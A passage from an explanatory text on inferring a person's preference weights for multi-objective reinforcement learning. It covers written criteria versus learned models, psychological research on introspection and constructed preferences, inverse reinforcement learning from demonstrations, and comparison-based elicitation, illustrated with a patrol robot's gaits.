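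Even the 43% figure for stories is probably too high. The time and order in which people posted their stories predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Adding timing to the list of spurious features shrank the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, and comparing only stories posted at similar points in the queue shrank it by about 30%. Some gap remains after either correction.

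In the test closest to the everyday meaning of putting something into words, the judge wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing any votes, and the team trained a network on the descriptions alone. It scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a network trained on the full text of the same 76,867 stories. The descriptions thus preserved 77% of what the criteria had missed. In a smaller run, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

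So most of what readers respond to in a story can be written down, one story at a time. It is harder to state in general which stories readers will like, and the network had to learn that from the votes. Similarly, an owner might describe a particular walk quite well but be unable to say what makes a walk good.

Two people also read texts where the full model did much better than the criteria. They often noted clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These properties were easy to spot, but when the team turned such descriptions into further criteria, the gap narrowed by at most 0.025 AUC. Novelty, for example, is hard to capture in a criterion because a judge that reads one text at a time has nothing to compare it with.

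Spangher and colleagues measured a difference between two kinds of model and ruled out some explanations for it, but they do not claim to have found tacit knowledge. No expert wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might have written better ones than the automated search found. They trained the full model only once for most tasks, so small gaps mean little.

The study is also about shared preference and treats one person's particular taste as noise. The gap for a single decision maker could be larger, because individual quirks may be harder to state than common standards, or smaller, because pooling people who disagree can create a gap by itself. When the team used the written criteria to predict which posts moderators had removed, the criteria reached only 0.606 for four Reddit communities together but 0.837 for the books community alone. Much of what had looked impossible to state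 was disagreement over which criteria matter, and an engineer who works with one owner doesn't have that problem.

### The cost of choosing by written criteria

A gap in AUC matters to users only if it changes what they get. Spangher and colleagues used the written criteria and the full model separately to choose the best text from a group of competing texts, then compared the choices with people's own. They call the difference in success rates selection regret. Over 523 story prompts, the chosen story was an upvoted one 66.7% of the time with the criteria and 72.8% with the full model, a selection regret of 6.1 percentage points. Random choice would have succeeded 54.2% of the time.

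Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, although several of these had 20 groups or fewer. It also tended to grow when the team deliberately widened the gap by deleting criteria.

Spangher and colleagues then looked at what happens when people select new texts by written criteria. They had language models generate stories, jokes and mathematical answers, added some human-written ones, and ranked each pool with both models. On average, the text that the full model ranked first stood at the 71st percentile of the criteria model's ranking, and the text that the criteria model ranked first stood at the 69th percentile of the full model's. They conclude that stressing written criteria loses unwritten preference, while the reverse does not happen. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

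The difference is only about two points, though the summary of the experiment rounds it to 0.7 against 0.6, and it was slightly reversed for mathematical answers. Nobody judged the generated texts, and the team did not train a model on either ranking, so this is weak evidence about what training would do. The qualities that each model scored highly are more informative. Among 7,236 generated stories, the written criteria gave high scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave them for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A developer who trained a writing system on the criteria would probably get eventful stories with a lot of dialogue.

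### People's own accounts of their choices

The criteria in the Spangher study came from automated searches and existing rubrics. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons for a choice, so asking the decision maker directly may not produce accurate criteria.

The classic argument is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, researchers posing as market surveyors asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, no shopper mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all of them denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. They gave other reasons.

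Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no direct introspective access" to the processes behind their judgments. They argued that people explaining a choice mostly report a plausible cause, much as an outside observer might.

This claim goes further than the experiment can support. In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest of several equal pairs. Position would then have affected the order of inspection, and a shopper who said that the last pair seemed slightly better would have described the comparison correctly. According to Wikipedia's *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had been too far-reaching.

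The narrower claim, that people readily give reasons that played no part in a choice, has held up better. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. For the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

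A person's overall impression can also distort their judgments of separate attributes. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing. Those who saw the cold one found them irritating, though his accent was the same in both. An owner who dislikes a robot's walk overall may likewise rate it as loud when it isn't.

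Giving reasons for a preference can also change it. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports a study in which 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, these students' ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams.

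In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. The likely explanation for the jam result, according to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, is that introspection draws attention to features that are salient but don't matter much. A taster who has to justify a rating may mention lumps because they are easy to mention, and then mark the jam down for them. Rating every attribute seems to do harm by making the options look more alike.

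Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since nobody is wrong to like a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead let students take home a poster and asked them some weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied than those who hadn't. Wilson and colleagues concede that attitudes formed by reflection might be better informed in some respects, but the students' lower satisfaction suggests that theirs weren't.

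Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported a similar effect with a different task in 1999. Basketball fans predicted the results of games less accurately after analysing their reasons. This supports the general idea, but it doesn't replicate the jam experiment, which had only 49 participants, so the size of the drop there remains uncertain. An engineer can still easily keep explanations from affecting the owner's choices by collecting the choices first.

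### Whether there is a preference to find

Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often construct a preference while they answer a question about it, and that the form of the question helps determine the result. If they are right, an engineer who elicits a preference may be recording something that didn't exist before the question, rather than, as assumed so far, a preference the person already had, even if they couldn't explain it.

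Slovic's early experiments compared two ways of eliciting preferences, matching and choice. In matching, people filled in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Slovic later had the same people choose between the options they had made equal. If matching had revealed a settled preference, the choices should have split about evenly. Most people instead chose whichever option was better on the attribute they considered more important.

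Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a larger effect in 1988. They asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, one that would reduce yearly deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and one that would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds chose the first. Other people saw the same figures without the $55 million and had to name the cost that would make the two programmes equally good. More than 90% named a lower figure, which implies that they would prefer the second programme if the first cost $55 million.

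No single way of weighing lives against money fits both groups' answers, although only the form of the question differed. Tversky and colleagues suggested that choosing encourages people to go by the most important attribute, while matching makes them convert one attribute into the other. Similarly, the owner of a patrol robot might pick the quieter walk every time when shown two clips, but give a figure that favours the faster walk when asked how many decibels a saved minute is worth.

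Economists have mostly replied that people are unprepared for such questions. Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback, and that odd results come from their first attempts at unfamiliar decisions. John List's 2003 study of sports-card traders supports this for at least one bias. Inexperienced traders were reluctant to swap an item they had just received for an equally good one, but experienced traders showed little reluctance.

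Consistent answers don't prove that a preference existed before the question was asked. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet almost everyone offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the amounts were arbitrary but sensible relative to one another.

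The number affected how much students would pay but hardly affected which product they valued more. This suggests that asking an owner to compare options is more reliable than asking for an exact limit or weight, because a preference can be too vague to support an exact value and still be definite enough to rank two options.

Community votes, on which much of the Spangher study relies, are partly constructed too, because people see how others have voted. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 by letting more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. They put some of these people into eight separate groups, where each person could see how often earlier members of the group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, but the songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least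 rarely did well. Upvotes probably reflect a similar mixture of shared taste and chance, and a model trained on them learns whatever part of both it can predict from the text.

In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade concluded from this debate that if people construct their preferences, researchers need something like a building code for doing it well. Researchers should help people consider all the relevant attributes and options, and check one form of question against another. An engineer could let the owner live with each gait for a few nights, ask for choices between gaits, and then ask the owner to rate each gait separately. If the ratings and the choices disagree about which gait is best, training on only one set would make the robot's gait depend on the form of the question.

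## Inferring weights from demonstrations

An engineer can also give the owner a remote control instead of asking questions. The owner walks the robot through the house at night in whatever way seems right, and the engineer looks for weights that would make the recorded walk the best one available. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces behaviour from a reward function.

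If the engineer knows nothing about the reward, too many reward functions fit the demonstrations. Even a reward of zero at every step fits, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because every policy is then equally good. The problem is much smaller when the objectives already have measures and only the weights are unknown. The patrol robot's two weights add up to 1, so the engineer has to find only one number.

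### Guess, compare, adjust

The usual method is a loop. The engineer guesses the weights and finds the policy that earns the most under them, either by training one or by looking it up among policies trained earlier. The engineer then compares that policy's returns with the demonstrator's. If the policy is faster and louder than the owner's walk, the guess put too much weight on speed, so the engineer lowers it and tries again. The loop ends when the returns match:

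μ(π_w) = μ_E

Here μ_E is the demonstrator's return vector, averaged over the recorded walks, and μ(π_w) is the expected return vector of the best policy for the weights w. If the owner's overall value for a policy is a weighted sum of its returns, then a policy whose return vector equals μ_E is worth as much to the owner as the demonstration, whatever the true weights are.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), gave a rule for adjusting the weights, known as a multiplicative-weights update. Without their rescaling of the returns, it is

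wᵢ ← wᵢ × (1 + √(2 ln k / N))^−(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ)

where k is the number of objectives and N the planned number of rounds. After each update, the engineer rescales the weights to add up to 1. An objective loses weight if the current policy scores higher on it than the demonstrator did, and gains weight if the policy scores lower.

Three gaits show how this works. The middle gait is now a better one than in the earlier example, with 7 on both objectives instead of 5.5, so some weights do select it:

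| Gait | Speed | Quietness | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.62 and 0.38 | Weights 0.38 and 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.96 | 5.04 |
| Middle | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Creeping | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 5.04 | 6.96 |

Suppose the owner demonstrates the middle gait, and the engineer plans 100 rounds with starting weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quietness. The brisk gait scores highest under these weights. Its return is 3 points higher than the owner's on speed and 5 points lower on quietness. With two objectives and 100 rounds, the number in brackets is 1.118. The update divides the weight on speed by 1.118³, which gives 0.57, and multiplies the weight on quietness by 1.118⁵, which gives 0.35. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. The middle gait now narrowly scores highest, and its returns match the owner's, so the loop stops after one adjustment.

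If the engineer starts with a weight of 0.2 on speed instead, the same calculation stops at 0.38. The earlier answer describes an owner who would give up about 1.6 points of quietness for a point of speed, while this one describes an owner who would want about 1.6 points of speed for a point of quietness. Both fit the demonstration equally well, so the engineer's answer depends on the first guess.

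### What a demonstration narrows down

If the weight on speed is w, the brisk gait scores 2 + 8w, the creeping gait scores 10 − 8w and the middle gait always scores 7. The middle gait is at least as good as the brisk one when w is at most 0.625, and at least as good as the creeping one when w is at least 0.375. A demonstration of the middle gait therefore shows only that the weight lies between 0.375 and 0.625. More recordings of the same walk would not narrow this range, because each would give the same two inequalities.

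As long as the robot has only these three gaits, the uncertainty does no harm, since every weight in the range selects the gait the owner wants. But it can cause problems when the options change. Suppose a software update adds a gait that scores 9 on speed and 5 on quietness. With a weight of 0.62 on speed, the new gait scores 7.5 and replaces the middle one, but with a weight of 0.38, it scores 6.5 and the robot keeps the middle gait.

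The engineer can also learn from how the owner responds to the update. If the owner tries the new gait and goes back to the middle one, the weight on speed can't be above 0.5, so the range shrinks to between 0.375 and 0.5. Demonstrations narrow the weights down best when the owner chooses in varied situations, because each situation rules out different weights. They help less when the same choice satisfies both objectives. On a carpet that muffles every step, a fast walk is also a quiet one, so the engineer learns little from the owner's choice about whether speed or quiet mattered.

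Lapses can also be informative. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version of the method, assumes that people usually choose the better option, and that they choose a worse one less often the worse it is. Suppose the chance of choosing a gait is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. An owner with a weight of 0.62 on speed would then choose the middle gait 48% of the time, the brisk one 46% and the creeping one only 7%. An owner with equal weights would choose the middle gait 58% of the time and each of the others 21%. The frequencies therefore distinguish two owners who have the same favourite gait, but only because the engineer has assumed a formula for people's mistakes. If the owner picks the brisk gait on some nights because a child has left the controls on that setting, the formula gives the wrong weight.

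### Copying the demonstrator's mistakes

If the owner demonstrates a walk that isn't the best under any weights, no method can find weights that fit it. Suppose the owner handles the remote control clumsily and the walk scores only 6 on both objectives. The middle gait scores 7 on each, so a competent robot wouldn't choose the owner's walk under any weights.

Abbeel and Ng, who proposed matching returns in 2004, allowed the result to be a mixture of policies, in which the robot picks one at random at the start and keeps to it. With these gaits, the only mixture that averages 6 on both objectives picks brisk or creeping with equal probability. The robot would match the owner's clumsy average by being loud half the time and slow the other half. Syed and Schapire see a weakness in such matching because it guarantees that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

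Their alternative treats the problem as a game. One player picks a policy, and the other picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstration. If the engineer knows that speed and quietness are both good, the first player should pick the middle gait, which gains a point over the demonstration whatever the weights are. The learned policy can therefore be better than the expert's, and with enough demonstrations and rounds it will be at most slightly worse. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, while the bound for Abbeel and Ng's method grows somewhat faster than linearly.

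This guarantee applies only to the policy. In the game, an opponent sets the weights, raising them on whatever objective the current policy does poorly on. An engineer who reads the final weights as the owner's preference is assuming something that Syed and Schapire did not prove.

The guarantee also concerns averages. A coin toss between the brisk and creeping gaits averages 5.5 on both objectives, so by the guarantee's standard it is better than the earlier middle gait, even for an owner who sleeps too lightly to tolerate any brisk night.

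### Reading weights off a trajectory

Ikenaga and Arai infer the weights by inverse reinforcement learning and then use them to rank finished Pareto-optimal policies, so the decision maker doesn't have to compare the policies one by one. They verified the method on a standard benchmark problem. An earlier version from 2018 started from random weights and trained a new agent for every guess at the weights, which becomes very slow with many objectives.

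In 2022 the same group at Chiba University published a variant that uses deep reinforcement learning. It replaces tables of values with neural networks, so it can handle continuous states such as positions and speeds. It also replaces the random search with the multiplicative-weights update. On a benchmark with continuous states, it estimated the weights better than the older method and a general-purpose search did, but it still has to train an agent in every round.

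Another way is to do all the training before seeing the demonstration. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, first train an agent that takes the weights as an input and adapts its behaviour to them. They run this agent under many different weightings and record the total reward it earns on each objective. Then they train a second network to predict the weights from these rewards. They can then infer the weights behind a new demonstration in less than a second by feeding its rewards into the second network.

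Dynamic weight-based preference inference was tested in three small grid worlds. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine can fetch any one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. In Traffic, an agent collects two items near a busy road and has to balance five objectives, including time, road rules and collisions. In Item Gathering, which has six objectives, an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent that it may want to help or obstruct.

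The ranges of weights that lead to each treasure are known exactly. Some of them, with each method's estimate from a perfect demonstration, are:

| Treasure | Weights on treasure that lead to it | Dynamic weights | Older Chiba method | Deep Chiba method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.08–0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5th | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 (wrong) | 0.12 |
| 6th | 0.15–0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 (wrong) |
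| 9th | 0.34–0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10th | 0.51–1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Lu and colleagues count any estimate within the range as correct, which is reasonable because all the weights in that range produce the same behaviour. Their method was right for all ten treasures by this measure, and the Chiba methods for eight or nine.

Their estimates for the wide ranges lie near the middle, at 0.42 for the 9th treasure and 0.75 for the 10th. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would be expected to do this when many weightings lead to the same treasure. Someone who fetches the 10th treasure might have a weight of 0.55 or 0.95, and the network will estimate 0.75 in both cases. For the owner who demonstrated the middle gait, it would probably estimate 0.5. The demonstration narrows the weight to a range, and the weightings on which the researchers trained the network determine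 where in that range the estimate falls.

The same ambiguity appears in the Traffic environment, which has more objectives. One simulated agent had a weight of 0.44 on avoiding collisions and always stayed off the road. The older Chiba method inferred a collision weight of zero, which also fits this behavior, because cars can hit an agent only on the road and an agent that stays off it for any reason will never be hit. The dynamic-weight method inferred the correct weight, perhaps because it had learned which weights usually go together in its training data.

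The deep Chiba method put nearly all the weight on time in all four Traffic scenarios, perhaps partly because of scale. Each extra step subtracts a point, while collisions and items usually number only one or two, so differences in time can dominate an update that uses raw differences. Syed and Schapire's original version rescales the differences before the update.

The dynamic-weight method also made mistakes. In Item Gathering, it estimated one agent's weight on red items as 0.07, when the true weight was 0.30. That estimate was about the same as its estimates for two agents whose true weights were much lower.

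### Testing with imperfect demonstrators

Lu and colleagues added unnecessary steps to 75% of the network's training examples to prepare it for imperfect demonstrators. When they tested it on demonstrations with one or two extra steps, it still identified the right range for all ten treasures.

The journal version, *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024), tests the method on demonstrations with more varied mistakes. In half of them, the agent sometimes takes its second- or third-best action. The method was again right every time in Deep Sea Treasure. For Traffic and Item Gathering, the researchers measured error by comparing the returns an agent earns under the inferred weights and under the true ones. The error was at least 94% lower than with either Chiba method in Traffic, and about 75% lower in Item Gathering.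 The new method was also between 50% and 95% faster, even including its training time.

Lu and colleagues also compared two ways of describing a demonstration to the network: by the rewards the agent earned, or by how often it visited each place. Describing visits worked better in Traffic. A careless agent may cross the road unharmed by luck, in which case its carelessness can be seen in its route but not in its rewards.

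These demonstrators were all simulated agents of the same kind that supplied the training data. The results therefore show that the network can reverse the simulator's procedure, including the kinds of error the researchers built in. People make errors that nobody has simulated, and Lu and colleagues named demonstrations by real people as a goal for later work. They have also applied the method to household energy use, where residents balance cost against comfort.

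### Several demonstrators and missing preferences

People in the same household might each walk the robot differently. If the engineer pools their demonstrations, the method will find weights for an average person who may not exist. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, keep the experts separate. They infer a vector of rewards for each expert and penalise differences between the vectors, assuming that the experts agree about what counts as fast or quiet and differ only in how much they value each. When a demonstration has no preference label, another network predicts the preference behind it. The agreement on rewards lets the system serve preferences that none of the experts had. It performed almost as well as the experts when every demonstration was labelled, and it remained competitive when labels were few or noisy.

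In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), Kim, Yoo and Woo have demonstrations from only two experts, such as one who favours speed and one who favours saving energy, and want to produce the whole range of compromises between them. The rewards are also unknown. Mixing the two sets of recordings in different proportions and imitating each mixture tends to produce an average of the experts' actions, which is often a poor compromise. For example, averaging the movements of a gallop and a slow walk may produce a stumble.

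Kim and colleagues instead infer a reward function for each of the two experts. They then look for new reward functions at chosen distances from those two, close to one and farther from the other, and train a policy on each. They repeat this from the new policies to fill in the range between the experts. The distance measure ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect which behaviour is best. They then train a single network on everything the policies did, with an extra input that sets where its behaviour falls between the two experts.

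Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged one, usually with speed and energy efficiency as the objectives. They scored each set of policies by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns the set covers. On average, the method scored 9.8% lower than a system trained on the true rewards, though it scored slightly higher on a simulated cheetah. The best competing method that learned from demonstrations scored 26.9% lower than the system trained on the true rewards. In a driving simulator, they recorded a comfortable driver who never changed lanes and a sporty one who overtook often. The policies between these two styles drove faster and changed lanes more as they approached the sporty style.

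An owner who can't state weights will probably find it easier to move a slider between two familiar styles. But the slider doesn't show how much energy the owner would spend to save a minute.

Other methods use demonstrations in place of weights when the system is already in use. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) show a trained system several demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, and the system adapts to the preference these imply. The researchers can also use safe demonstrations to convey a limit that nobody has stated as a number. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) combine demonstrations from different people and keep a distribution over possible weights, which they then adjust interactively.

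### Priorities in strict order

Some people don't trade off their objectives at all. The owner who rejects every gait below 5 on quietness, for example, cares about speed only among the gaits that remain. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) infer such priorities from a person's observed preferences. They call the order lexicographic, meaning that an objective matters only when the person is indifferent between the options on every objective above it.

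The range of indifference can change which gait wins. If the owner counts every gait that scores above 5 as equally quiet, the fastest of them wins. That is the middle gait from the earlier example, with 5.5 on both objectives, which no weights could select. If every decibel counts, the creeping gait wins and speed never matters. Hüyük and colleagues illustrate their method with two medical examples, inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplantation, where doctors may well put one aim ahead of another.

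### Learning what people mean by a value

These priorities and weights all depend on how the objectives are defined. Values such as comfort or professionalism are hard to define because people share the names but nobody has turned them into formulas. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore learn the definitions separately from the weights. They learn what a value means from experts' judgments of how much better one trajectory expresses it than another. They then use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer each person's weights from that person's own behaviour.

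Behaviour is a poor source for definitions of values because it mainly shows which option people rank first. If a person always chooses a over b and c, any reward function that ranks a highest will fit, whether it ranks b above c or below it. A value's definition has to rank b and c too, since someone else may have only those two options.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also use an example to caution against reading too much into a weight. A driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted twice, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the slower and greener motorway. The routes differ so much more on sustainability than on efficiency that the difference outweighs the doubled weight, and an observer might wrongly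 conclude that sustainability matters more to this driver.

They evaluate the method on simulated firefighters, who balance professional caution against saving as many lives as possible, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. Correlated values complicate the driving case, as the carpet complicates the patrol robot's.

In a second study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a whole society. They assume that people largely agree about what the values mean, and sort people into groups, each with one set of weights and one policy. They ask for comparisons instead of demonstrations, because rewards inferred from behaviour may fail to distinguish between options that nobody chose.

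### When the demonstration misleads

Many people can't demonstrate what they want. An owner can steer a four-legged robot but can't move its twelve joints one by one, and the remote control may not offer the right gait. Suppose it has only two settings, brisk and creeping, and the owner's true weight on speed is 0.45. The owner would prefer a gait between the two but, without that option, chooses the creeping one. An engineer who assumes all three gaits were available will conclude that the weight is below 0.375, and the robot will creep from then on. The engineer can infer only that the weight is below 0.5. To interpret a demonstration, the engineer has to know what else the demonstrator could have done. The owner could also show a clip of an animal with the right walk, but then the robot has to imitate the motion itself, and weights on speed and quietness are of little use.

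Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. If a nervous owner steers slowly every night for fear of hitting the furniture, a formula for occasional lapses won't correct the error, because the slowness is constant and looks exactly like a preference for quiet. The weights may also change during a single movement. Most of the methods above assume that one set applies throughout, but *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers different weights for different stretches of time in human movement.

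The most serious problem for tacit preferences is that the owner may care about something that isn't on the list of objectives. Syed and Schapire measure this as representation error, the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the listed objectives. The gap accumulates over time, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a gap of 0.1 points per step weakens their guarantee by 20 points, when the highest possible return is 100.

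The loop may find weights that fit the demonstrations perfectly but misrepresent what the owner wants. An owner might walk the robot slowly because its claws scratch the floor at speed. Slow walks are also quiet, so the method assigns a high weight to quietness, and its returns match the owner's. If the engineer later trains a gait that is both fast and quiet, the robot will adopt it and scratch the floor. Similarly, an owner may repeatedly demonstrate a natural-looking walk, but this will not affect the result unless one of the objectives measures how natural the walk looks.

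## Inferring weights from comparisons and instructions

An owner who can't steer the robot well can usually still watch two walks and pick the better one. The engineer chooses which walks to show, so the owner doesn't have to produce the right gait. The engineer also knows which walk the owner rejected, having chosen both. As with demonstrations, the objectives and their measures are given, and only the weights are unknown.

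To allow for lapses, most methods use the same formula as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With only two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If v_A and v_B are the return vectors of two trajectories, and w · v is the weighted sum of a vector's entries, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(w · v_A) / (e^(w · v_A) + e^(w · v_B))

If the two options have equal scores, the owner is equally likely to pick either. The chance of picking the higher-scoring option is 73% if it leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three.

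Suppose the engineer considers only three weights on speed, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and thinks them equally likely. The owner watches the middle gait, which scores 7 on both speed and quietness, and the brisk gait, which scores 10 on speed and 2 on quietness. The owner picks the middle one.

| Weight on speed | Middle gait's score | Brisk gait's score | Chance of picking the middle gait | Probability before | Probability after |
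|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.0 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8.4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The engineer multiplies each weight's earlier probability by the chance that an owner with that weight would have given this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average weight on speed falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The weight of 0.8 is still possible, because an owner who cares mostly about speed would pick the middle gait one time in five.

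The size of the update depends on the scale of the scores. If the engineer had scored the same gaits from 0 to 100, every lead would be ten times larger, and the probability of the 0.8 weight would drop below one in a million after a single answer. One careless click could then permanently skew the estimate. Engineers can add a "temperature" to the formula, a number that sets how noisy the answers are, but they have to guess or learn that number too.

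### Choosing the next question

Owners won't answer hundreds of questions, so each one should reveal as much as possible. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, which means picking the question whose answer will remove the most total probability on average. In the example, the three probabilities added up to 1 before the answer and to 0.63 after the multiplication, so the answer removed 0.37. With two options, volume removal picks the question whose answer the engineer finds hardest to predict.

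*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw in that rule. The answer is also impossible to predict when the two clips are identical, and the paper proves that no question scores higher on volume removal than such a pair. The method works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at other, more useful ones. Even then, the clips can be too similar to tell apart. For example, to find out how fast a robot arm should reach for a plate, when any speed up to 10 metres per second is possible, under the rule, the owner would choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

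Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by expected information instead:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the engineer's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the engineer knew the weights, which is the owner's hesitation. A good question is therefore one the owner can answer easily but whose answer the engineer can't predict.

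The two rules disagree about what to ask the owner next in the example, where the creeping gait scores 2 on speed and 10 on quietness:

| Next question | Engineer's prediction | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle gait or the same gait again | 50% to 50% | 0 |
| Middle or creeping | 48% to 52% | 0.29 |
| Brisk or creeping | 30% to 70% | 0.45 |
| Middle or brisk, a second time | 80% to 20% | 0.23 |

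Volume removal ranks the useless question highest and the choice between middle and creeping next. Expected information favours the choice between brisk and creeping, although the engineer already has a fair idea of the answer. An owner with a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 would give the same answer 99 times out of 100, and only an owner with equal weights would hesitate.

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules on simulated users, and learned the weights faster with expected information in all four tasks. They then tested the rules with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and with 12 on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. People found the questions chosen by expected information easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those answers. *Learning Reward Functions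 from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines comparisons with demonstrations, reports that expected information reduces wrong answers most in the early questions.

Letting owners also say that two walks are about equal requires another assumption, the smallest difference a person can perceive, but it consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the simulations. To decide when to stop asking, Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty. They prove that this is the best time to stop under their assumptions. The penalty can also be lower for pairs that differ mainly in one objective, which may be easier for people to interpret.

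### How many comparisons are enough

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) model a user who has fixed weights and prefers the policy with the higher weighted sum, but calls two policies indistinguishable if their sums differ by ε or less. They prove that with k objectives, their algorithm needs on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons, so doubling the number of objectives slightly more than doubles the number of comparisons.

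The algorithm first finds the best policy for each objective and asks the user which of these they like most. It then uses that policy as a benchmark to measure the value of other policies. For each comparison, it mixes the better policy of the pair with doing nothing, which scores zero on every objective.

For example, suppose an owner has a weight of 0.4 on speed, so the creeping gait is worth 6.8 and the brisk gait 5.2. The owner prefers the creeping gait. The engineer then asks whether the owner would rather have the brisk gait every night, or the creeping gait on 70% of nights and no patrol on the rest. The owner picks the brisk gait at 70% but the mixture at 80%, and can't decide at about 76%. The brisk gait is therefore worth 0.76 times as much as the creeping one, which gives an equation for the weight w:

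2 + 8w = 0.76 × (10 − 8w)

The solution is 0.4. Each answer halves the range of possible percentages, so seven answers narrow it to within one percentage point.

The guarantee on the result is weaker than the one on the number of questions. In the better of two versions, the value the user loses by getting the learned policy instead of the ideal one is at most proportional to k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3). If the user could notice differences a thousand times smaller, this bound would shrink only tenfold. Both guarantees are growth rates, so an engineer can't use them to work out whether a particular robot needs 20 questions or 200.

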